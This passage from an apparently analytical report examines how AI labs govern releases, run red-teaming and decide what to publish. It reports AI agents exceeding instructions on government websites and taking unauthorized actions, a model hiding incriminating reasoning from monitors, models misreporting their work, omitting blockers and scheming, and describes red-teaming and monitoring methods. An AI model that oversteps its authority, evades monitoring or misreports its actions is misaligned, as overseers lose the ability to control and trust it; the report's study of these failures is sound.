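The dates do not quite fit that explanation. The two announcements came only eleven days apart, and OpenAI's wording suggests that the two-week pause was over by August 18. If so, the pause began by August 4, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the halt in July, after the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction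 to that attack specifically. But it wrote in its own announcement that it restricted the use of advanced models on its research computers immediately afterwards, and it cited both the attack and Astra as reasons for urgency. Most likely, the attack started the pause, and the rule about Critical models then gave OpenAI a further reason to keep some of the work on hold.

OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating by the time it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so they could fix weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI did not release another model, which had played a key part in the Hugging Face attack. Fortune says the company has deactivated that model.

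The evidence for launching Astra was mixed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model kept within its permitted limits better than its predecessor, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it was better at hiding incriminating thoughts from the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI said this had appeared largely in tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company accepted weaker monitoring because the model seemed to need less of it, though it said it took the trend seriously and was still investigating.

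According to the overview, a model in Astra's class must now pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's own staff can use it. For the most serious alerts during training, the safety, security and research staff on call now have the authority to stop training without first persuading an executive.

Three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI paused training again. On Friday, September 25, it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. Condon reports that the pause followed within hours, and that OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

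The following Monday the company confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying this version "didn't quite meet the bar." It was more persistent than GPT-6 Astra in completing tasks. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse on two evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within its authorized scope and whether it truthfully reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model tended not to check back for directions. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Ray and others describe a cancellation. In practice, OpenAI moved on to a new version.

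The day after the cancellation, OpenAI added an appendix to the published safety report for GPT-6 Astra. According to the report's change log (OpenAI, 2026), the appendix covers "dots", always-on agents that run on the existing model. An agent that never switches off has more opportunities to exceed its instructions, the fault that had just led to GPT-6.1's cancellation. It is unclear from the appendix alone whether OpenAI held a full review or treated the agents as a new feature of an approved model. People disagreed over the same question about GPT-4 Turbo in 2023.

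### Habit, rule or pressure

OpenAI has a long habit of pausing after it finds a fault. It withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and earlier in 2026 it suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks, repaired it and restored access. The August pause also followed a failure that had already happened, but it was much larger and more expensive. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

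OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before any customer had used the model. The model failed on its behavior, while the Preparedness Framework mainly covers dangerous capabilities. The closer precedent is OpenAI's promise in May 2025, after the flattery episode, to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI does not seem to have linked the two publicly, but our inference is that they are connected, which suggests that a rule written after one mistake helped prevent another.

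Outside pressure was also intense. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if needed. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, members of Congress had introduced a bill in July that would require companies to be able to shut down their models. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra three days after disclosing the incidents on government websites and one day before its president was due at a White House meeting on AI. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

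But OpenAI also faced pressure to launch. Condon quotes President Trump saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," and a delay gives customers a reason to try a rival's model. Pressure can explain why OpenAI was willing to give up a launch that month, but it takes the two evaluations to explain why GPT-6 Astra passed and GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

OpenAI also gave up less than it may seem by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, because its customers already had other new models. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two further models the week before.

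OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most alignment tests. On two tests, however, they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. OpenAI launched them with extra instructions in its coding tool that substantially reduce these omissions. The omissions resemble one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Outsiders cannot tell whether they were milder this time or OpenAI had changed its standard, because OpenAI has not said what score would have been too low.

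Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." His objection also applies to the cancellation. By the standard set out earlier, GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's review can stop a launch the company wanted. It is still unknown whether the review would do so when a competitor was ahead and the press was not paying attention.

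### Anthropic: holding back with and without a rule

Anthropic made its first important release decision before it had any formal procedure. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, as it explained a year later, chose to use the model for safety research rather than release it. *Time* reported that the founders feared setting off a race. They had just closed a large funding round, so they had the money to wait. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started the race. Its reason was that Claude was no longer as far ahead of the models available to the public.

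Anthropic had held back a model to avoid leading the field, but that reason depended on what competitors did, and it did not last. In March 2024, the company released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the model beat its rivals on most common tests.

By May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had a written policy under which the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, was the Responsible Scaling Officer at the time. After testing the model, the company could not rule out that it would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic therefore applied its stricter safeguards without waiting for proof that they were necessary. It added filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and more than 100 measures to protect the model's weights from theft.

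Outside advisers influenced the launch but could not veto it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version and advised Anthropic not to release it, even to its own staff, because the model schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version in which it judged the problem largely fixed. The published report includes Apollo's advice, so outsiders can compare it with Anthropic's decision.

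In April 2026, Anthropic again kept a model from the general public. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to a limited group of companies and other organizations to strengthen their defenses. The report on the model says this decision did not follow from the company's written policy. It also describes a new 24-hour alignment review before staff could use an early version widely.

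The decision about Mythos is closer to the one in 2022 than to the one in 2025, since Anthropic's leaders held the model back though no rule required it. This could be a founding imprint, but the founders still run the company and, as with the Stanford firms, it is hard to separate a lasting imprint from the influence of a founder who has stayed. The model was also expensive to run, so a small release was less of a sacrifice.

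Access to Mythos was restricted, but Nolan reports that its successor, Claude Mythos 5, still took unauthorized actions during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, one of two incidents that came to light in late July 2026. In mid-August, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Around the start of September, it revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. If the pause began soon after the incidents, Anthropic was publicly defending its pace while part of its training was paused. A pause that a company reveals only afterwards may protect people just as well, but nobody outside can check when it started, what it covered or who ordered it.

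### Google DeepMind: internal councils and early warnings

Little is publicly known about the ethics board that DeepMind's founders had asked Google for, and Google never disclosed its members. DeepMind later set up its own review committee. Its best-documented decision was about AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes. Before releasing it in 2021, DeepMind asked more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biology, biosecurity and human rights whether AlphaFold could help someone make a weapon. DeepMind concluded that the benefits clearly outweighed the risks and made the code and a large set of predictions freely available.

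The Responsibility and Safety Council, led by the chief operating officer and the vice president for responsibility, now does this work. It reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. A separate AGI Safety Council under Shane Legg advises on extreme risks. Specialists outside the model's development team run some of the tests and report to the council. This makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass those tests.

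In August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its main model that spends longer reasoning, to subscribers to its most expensive plan. Tests had suggested that the model might have reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google added safeguards before the release. Much less is public about who advised on this release than about who advised on AlphaFold's, although Deep Think was a commercial product with more conceivable misuses.

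Google's product managers made its most visible withdrawal in February 2024, when they stopped Gemini from making pictures of people three weeks after launching the feature. They did so because it had produced inaccurate historical scenes, including some with racially diverse Nazi soldiers. The feature returned about six months later. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a case in which either council refused a launch, so the councils' public record consists mainly of approvals.

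Google's decision on Deep Think was the third of its kind in about three months. Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out a danger, and OpenAI did the same with its ChatGPT agent in July. The three companies had very different founders and owners, so a founding imprint does not explain well why they all acquired the habit at about the same time. They had similar written policies, similar worries about biological risks and models of similar ability, and each could see what the others were doing.

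The table compares each company's reviews with its own earlier practice.

| Company and period | Persisted | Weakened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020–2023 | Staff review before some launches | Advance checks on customers' products; authority of the joint board | Joint board with Microsoft |
| Microsoft, 2019–2023 | Internal review of sensitive uses | Approval before testing, in India | Joint board with OpenAI |
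| OpenAI, December 2023–2025 | Executives' final say | Time, for GPT-4o in 2024; weight given to testers' doubts, in April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group; independent board committee; bad behavior as grounds for refusal |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Pausing and repairing after a fault | Ability to monitor a model's reasoning | Evaluation before internal use; power of on-call staff to pause training; refusal of a planned launch |
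| Anthropic, 2022–2024 | Founders' final say | Reluctance to lead competitors | Written policy and a named officer |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Founders' final say | None evident | Stricter safeguards when tests cannot exclude a danger |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Willingness to hold back a model without a rule | None evident | 24-hour review before wide internal use; pause in training |
| Google DeepMind, 2021–2025 | Review by an internal committee | Public detail about outside advice | AGI Safety Council; early-warning levels |

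## Red-teaming: from a few experts to a standing function

Red-teaming takes its name from Cold War military exercises in which a "red" team played the Soviet side. AI developers borrowed the practice from computer security. How much testers can contribute to a release review depends on what they see, how long they have and what the company does with their reports. OpenAI, for example, launched a flattering version of GPT-4o even though some testers had doubts about it.

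### From a finding to a repair

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs a round of outside testing. Staff first ask who might be harmed, by what and by whom, and then choose testers to match those risks. They prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and signs of power-seeking for GPT-4, but were more concerned with misleading pictures and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3.

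Staff then decide which version of the model the testers will use, and every choice has a drawback.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early, without safeguards | What the model can do before anyone restrains it | Hard to use, and soon out of date |
| Partly safeguarded | Whether the model refuses dangerous requests | Differs from the product people will get |
| Nearly finished, with outer safeguards | Where the defenses have gaps | May still lack monitoring and enforcement |
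| Released product | How the whole system behaves | The public already has it |

Testers record each finding in a set format, typically with the prompt, the model's output, the type of harm and a severity rating. OpenAI's staff compare the findings with company policy, and if no policy applies, they decide whether to write one. Engineers fix what they can, and testers may then try again. The most useful prompts go into automated tests that staff can easily rerun on later models.

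Testers who talked to GPT-4o in 2024 found that it sometimes imitated their voices when it answered. The fault could help fraudsters, and users plainly didn't want it. OpenAI added safeguards and built a test that detects when the model departs from its approved voices. A fixed set of tests would probably have missed the problem, because few people would think to check for it before hearing it happen.

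When red-teaming finds a fault, the company still has to decide whether to delay the launch. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold people accountable for the risks it uncovers. Without these, a company can complete every step of red-teaming and still launch without fixing the fault.

### Small groups and a crowd

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018. The team mainly looked for security weaknesses at first, and later looked for harmful outputs as well. Microsoft calls red-teaming a first step that has to be followed by work to measure and manage the risks. Microsoft says dozens of its experts spent hundreds of hours probing its Bing chatbot, but the chatbot still went on to insult users. Even a large effort by an experienced company can miss or fail to fix a fault that the public quickly finds.

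OpenAI assessed the risks of GPT-3 before releasing it, but it began regularly using outside red-teamers in 2022, with the image generator DALL-E 2. According to a press article preserved in the AI Incident Database, the first group had 23 researchers.

Anthropic tried a much larger group that same year. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 people in the United States, nearly all recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, tried to make a chatbot behave badly. After each turn, they picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end of each conversation they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic assigned them at random, without their knowing which model they had, to models of three sizes, each in four versions: one without special safety measures, one given written examples of good behavior,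 one that generated 16 replies and offered only the two its scoring system judged least harmful, and one trained on people's judgments of its answers.

The workers made 38,961 attacks. As models grew larger, those trained on human judgments became harder to attack, but the other versions showed no clear trend. The models that filtered their replies resisted best at every size, though often by being evasive. Giving a model written examples of good behavior made hardly any difference, which contradicted Anthropic's earlier results from fixed tests. A model that does better on a fixed test can therefore be no safer when people try to break it.

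About 50 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, or around 620 each, while the others averaged about 28. Anthropic did not know what the workers were experts in, so the method was better suited to finding insults in a model's output than to checking whether its recipe for a nerve agent would work.

OpenAI went back to specialists for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it began recruiting in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and engaged more than 50 experts in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. The experts tested the areas that seemed most dangerous, then tested again after OpenAI added safeguards. OpenAI admits that most of them had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its way of finding them favored the risks academics and AI companies already had in mind.

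One of these outside groups, the Alignment Research Center, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It concluded that the model probably could not do so yet, but the center never had access to the final version. Its evaluation team later became METR, one of the organizations that reported on the Hugging Face incident.

### A permanent pool of testers

In September 2023, OpenAI invited applications to a Red Teaming Network, a pool of paid experts it could call on throughout the year instead of recruiting a new group before each big launch. Members might work as little as five to ten hours a year, often under confidentiality agreements. The network made it easier to find the right specialist, but members who work so few hours may never learn what OpenAI did with their findings.

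In 2024, OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o, more than four times as many as two years earlier. The testing ran in four phases, starting with 10 people and ending with 65. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) credits dozens of the testers by name.

Anthropic built a permanent team, the Frontier Red Team. In 2023 the company reported that it had spent more than 150 hours over six months testing its models with biosecurity experts. Two years later, *Fortune* reported that the team had about 15 researchers and belonged to the policy department, so it also helped explain new dangers to governments. This position gives the team's findings an audience outside the company, but it does not by itself give the team the power to block a launch.

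Governments also began testing models. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, and the United States soon created its own. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major models before and after release. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. The institutes can bring in government specialists on weapons and cyberattacks whom a company could not easily hire.

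As the number of models grew, developers also automated much of the testing. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes both outside testing and automated testing. For the automated tests, OpenAI used prompts from human testers as examples, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used GPT-4 again to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request. Such tests can show within hours whether an old fault has returned. They are narrower than a person's tests, however, because each one is based on something a tester has already found.

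Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks of using human testers. Testers may suffer from repeated exposure to disturbing material, and those with early access can gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. More capable models also require more knowledgeable testers, since someone has to recognize when a scientific answer is good enough to be dangerous. Automation reduces testers' exposure to disturbing material but does little to reduce the need for expertise.

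### From months to days at OpenAI

On April 11, 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testing had lasted six months for GPT-4, but testers had only days for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released the following week, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week and that a current tester called the approach "reckless." A person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

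The newspaper's sources also objected to what OpenAI was testing. The company had promised to give models extra training to find out how much they could help someone make a biological weapon, but it had reportedly done this only with older, weaker models. It also let testers examine "checkpoints," unfinished versions that engineers later changed.

Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automated tests had saved time and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. It also argued that there was no agreed standard for the extra training and that it openly reported what it had done. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the shorter testing time, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

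The comparison with GPT-4 is inexact because GPT-4's six months covered many versions. OpenAI did its own adversarial testing of the launch version on March 10, 2023, four days before release. A tester who received only that version would have had about as little time as a tester of o3.

More testers can also make up for some of the lost time. Suppose 50 experts each spend two hours a week on a model for 26 weeks, for a total of 2,600 hours, while 100 testers working full-time for five days put in 4,000 hours. If a fault appears at random about once in every 1,000 hours, the short campaign has a 98% chance of finding it, compared with 93% for the long one. But if engineers need two weeks to repair a fault and test the model again, they can do this 13 times during the long campaign, while the short one ends before they can do it once. Some discoveries also depend on earlier ones, since people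 take time to learn what a new model can do and where it is weak.

OpenAI's argument about automation is reasonable for faults it already knows about, but the crowdworker study gives reason to doubt it for unknown ones, because the human attackers' results contradicted the fixed tests. METR, which tested o3 for OpenAI, wrote that it had relatively little time and used simple tools, and that more effort might have brought out better performance from the model. Unlike the eight sources, METR spoke on the record, and its statement supports their account at least for one outside group. Together with the single week OpenAI allowed for testing catastrophic risks before launching GPT-4o, the statement suggests that testing time had been getting shorter for at least a year.

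### What outside testers have to accept

Testers who get more access may have to accept more control over what they can publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account, but they could not tell whether the report left anything out as a result.

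Such terms seem to be common. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access to private information through individually negotiated contracts, which the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Most outside assessments rely only on public information and released products. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR or Apollo Research, so they know these contracts firsthand, but their organizations would also benefit if developers had to grant more access.

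According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received one early version of the model on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5, 12 days after Apollo first saw it. Apollo found no blatant misconduct, but the model remarked so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo thought its good behavior proved little and declined to give a formal assessment without substantial further experiments. Short deadlines are a bigger problem when a model can tell it is being tested, because testers first have to design situations that it will take for real.

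Some outsiders now have more access than they used to. In 2025, OpenAI let the British institute examine the safeguards on its ChatGPT agent using versions and internal details that it did not give to the public. The institute's American counterpart found two security flaws in the same product, which OpenAI says it fixed within one business day. Access has become more unequal. A government institute or a well-known evaluator may learn more about a system than anyone outside OpenAI could in 2022, while a specialist who joins for an afternoon may see only a chat window.

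### Why red-teaming spreads so easily

Companies can red-team almost any product. Microsoft's team carried out 80 operations on 100 products between 2021 and early 2025. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. A company can use similar staff and reporting forms for all four types.

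Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, make the same point in general terms. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 engineers, product managers, researchers and others in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. They conclude that practices suited to many kinds of product, such as red-teaming, are easy to spread within a company.

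Their interviews suggest another reason, though they do not apply it to red-teaming in particular. Ethics staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over getting them fixed. Measuring a problem need not interfere with anyone's plans, but fixing it may delay a product team or make it give up an attractive feature. One interviewee, at a company with a well-defined release procedure, recalled being brought in three months before an important launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Two interviewees said that some faults that later made headlines were known before release, but that fixing them had not been a priority.

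If red-teaming is like the other work Ahlawat and colleagues describe, managers can welcome it partly because it leaves the launch decision with them. This is an inference from limited evidence. The researchers interviewed ethics staff, some of whom they found through personal contacts and referrals, and these staff may underestimate how often product teams listen to them. The companies are not named, and three were social media firms, so it is unclear how many trained advanced models. Red-teaming may also have spread because it saves companies from embarrassing launches, or because governments and business customers began to ask for it.

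Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warn that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater." Ahlawat and colleagues advise companies to count how often they approve a product change even though it breaches an ethics limit. An AI developer could likewise count the serious red-team findings that remain open on launch day, which would help show whether its red-teaming offers real protection.

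DALL-E 2 is a useful test of the explanation because its testers did change the release. The 23 researchers advised OpenAI to let only trusted users try the system at first, and it did, starting with about 400 people in April 2022. OpenAI also asked these users not to share realistic pictures of faces. In May, Joanne Jang of OpenAI wrote that this had been effective and that the company would begin to admit up to 1,000 people a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* reports that OpenAI later lifted the limit on faces after adding protections against fake pictures of public figures. OpenAI moved to a wider trial in July.

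So red-teamers can influence a launch without formal power. But their advice fitted OpenAI's existing habit of releasing systems in stages, and it was easy to follow because DALL-E 2 had no paying customers to disappoint. *Wired* reported that some testers wanted OpenAI to launch without the ability to generate faces. That would have removed one of the system's main attractions, and OpenAI restricted sharing instead.

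## Publication norms: what companies share and withhold

Anthropic published the 38,961 attacks that crowdworkers made on its chatbots in 2022 so that other researchers could study them, but it never published the chatbots' weights. A company can share some things and withhold others, so asking whether an AI developer is "open" is rarely useful.

A developer may publish four kinds of material. Research findings are ideas that apply to more than one model, such as a better training method. Technical details describe a particular model, including its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Model weights let anyone with suitable hardware run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards. Safety results are what the developer has learned about a model's dangers from red-teaming, other tests or accidents.

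Publishing also carries more risk in AI than in most sciences. Shevlane points out in *Artefacts of Intelligence* that AI researchers build the things they study, and that other people can repurpose and use them. Publication in AI can therefore give readers the object of study as well as information about it, unlike in a field such as astronomy.

### OpenAI's promise and its private limits

OpenAI's launch announcement of December 2015, which the Future of Life Institute reposted, strongly encouraged researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code. About three weeks later, OpenAI's founders were privately discussing when to stop publishing everything, according to correspondence collected by Internal Tech Emails. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had sent Elon Musk an essay against open AI and asked for his counterarguments. The essay described a scenario in which AI improves very suddenly and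 a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one. Ilya Sutskever reasoned that in this scenario, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe system. He concluded, and Musk agreed, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science."

OpenAI published this exchange in 2024, when Musk was suing it, to show that he had agreed. The main text of its post ends the quotation just before a parenthesis, which VentureBeat gives in full. In it, Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes." Openness was therefore partly a way to hire people, and the researchers who joined because of the public promise had no way of knowing that at least two founders expected it to end.

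An undated mission page, apparently from OpenAI's first years, was more specific than the launch announcement. In it, the company promised not to keep information private "for private benefit," but expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. Outsiders can fairly judge whether OpenAI kept this promise by whether it later withheld information for safety or for its own advantage.

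In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its research. It expected to do less traditional publishing in the future, citing safety and security concerns but not competition. It expected the same concerns to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on that clause ten months later, when *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, although it often needed several tries and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. It published a paper and a much smaller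 version of the model, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI quoted the Charter, called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it announced a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects after each one. MIT Technology Review describes this as a change of position, so OpenAI seems to have worked out the procedure as it went along.

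| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Research paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the first six months; a standard agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | Software for detecting GPT-2's text |

By August, OpenAI had four research partners studying the full GPT-2 model. Cornell University studied whether people believed its text, the Middlebury Institute explored how terrorists and extremists might use it, the University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin looked at how well software could detect its output. In one group of Cornell's readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, though a person had picked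 out the better GPT-2 samples. Middlebury's researchers trained versions of the model on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and found that these versions could produce propaganda for each.

OpenAI's software caught about 95% of the full model's text, but such a detector can still be wrong about most of the articles it flags. If 1 article in 100 is synthetic, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the real ones, then out of 10,000 articles it will flag 95 synthetic ones and 495 real ones. About five in six flagged articles would be real. If the detector were right about 99.9% of both synthetic and real articles, which is roughly the accuracy OpenAI thought a detector would need, about nine in ten flagged articles would be synthetic.

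In August, results from the Cornell research made OpenAI more cautious about releasing models. In November, OpenAI reported that readers in the research had rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public and 6.07 for the one before that. The small increase over the public version made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Comparing each version with its predecessor is a sensible way to measure what a release adds, but small increases can add up to a dangerous model even if no single release looks dangerous.

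The delay also had a limit, because others could build the same model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size version. Later that month, two recent Brown University graduates published one, using about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. By November, even larger models were public, and OpenAI finished the release mainly to give others a complete example of a staged release. Several groups followed that example for a while. The Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face adopted staged releases, and AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator.

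Concern for safety best explains how OpenAI handled GPT-2. The company had no product to protect, described its method well enough for others to copy, and published the full model's weights after nine months, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. A wish for publicity does not explain why it spent months working with partners and releasing the model in stages. Critics did suspect a publicity stunt, and initially withholding the full model did bring attention to OpenAI, which set up its for-profit subsidiary a month later.

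### Competition and GPT-4

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private in 2020 partly to control misuse. In a comment to a US government agency, it recalls that selling access would also help pay for its research (OpenAI, 2024). The company still published GPT-3's size and a description of its training data.

In March 2023 OpenAI stopped publishing technical details too. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* leaves out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Yet OpenAI also published a long account of the model's dangers and its work to reduce them. It had kept the Charter's commitment to share safety research better than its critics acknowledged.

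Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI's secrecy was primarily about competition. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, also quotes him as telling *The Verge* that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to favor open-sourcing, because AI would one day be too powerful to give away. But he conceded that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side." The secrecy broke the promise on OpenAI's early mission page.

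Sutskever's admission of error is strange, given that he had predicted in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open. The recruiting argument for openness had probably weakened by 2023, since a company with the most famous product in AI had less need of openness to attract people. Mollman suggests legal liability as another possible reason. Artists were already suing the makers of image generators over their training data, and a developer that describes its dataset may help future plaintiffs.

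OpenAI's best safety argument was for keeping model weights private. In its 2024 comment, it described working with Microsoft to cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own computers. But OpenAI also wrote that even its most capable models were not rated as especially risky. If that rating was right, being able to cut off users made little difference for the time being, and safety alone was a weak reason to keep those particular weights private.

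### Open weights again in 2025

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, its first such release since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the larger model as nearly equal on core reasoning tests to o4-mini, which OpenAI was then selling. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss* reports that anyone could use either model commercially and that the smaller one could run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* notes that OpenAI did not release the training data or the underlying code.

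In 2025, days after the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave away a strong reasoning model, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI was on the wrong side of history about open source. Later that year, OpenAI released an open model, and Altman spoke of building "democratic" AI infrastructure. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, repeats the phrase "wrong side of history" but adds that the company was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property to itself. Two days after the open model's release, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and kept its weights private.

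Safety can explain why OpenAI delayed its 2025 open-weight models for more tests, but not why it wanted to release them. Competition can explain the release, because developers who wanted weights they could run themselves were turning to Chinese models. But competition also explains OpenAI's secrecy in 2023, so competition alone doesn't predict whether the company will publish or withhold. A stricter version would be that OpenAI withholds whatever gives it a lead and releases what its rivals already release. That version would be wrong if, for example, OpenAI published the weights of its best model while it was ahead.

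| OpenAI release | Weights | Technical details | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Public after nine months | Paper, but no training data | Partners' studies of misuse |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Private | Size and a description of the data | Discussion of bias and misuse |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Private | Almost none | Long report on dangers and safeguards |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Public | Design, but no training data | Tests of a deliberately harmful version |

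### Google DeepMind and Meta

DeepMind hired academics and let them keep publishing, with regular papers in *Nature* on game-playing programs and later on proteins. Google's own researchers were just as open. In 2017 they published the transformer, the design OpenAI used for all its GPT models. *The Washington Post* reported that in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company would now share papers only after turning the work into products.

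In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months and had a review process in which authors often had to persuade several colleagues. According to the report, the company was most reluctant to publish methods that rivals could use, or results that made its Gemini models look bad. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that its new policies would preserve its teams' ability to publish. Companies ordinarily withhold useful methods, but withholding unflattering results is worse for safety because outsiders may need them to decide how far to trust a model.

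AlphaFold 3 is a rare case in which outsiders could see what was missing. DeepMind had released the code for the previous version, but in May 2024 it described the new one in *Nature* without the code, while a sister company was using the system to develop drugs. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. Six months after the paper appeared, DeepMind released the code and made the weights available to academics. Scientists were able to protest because biologists expect a *Nature* paper to come with code, and they noticed at once that this one didn't.

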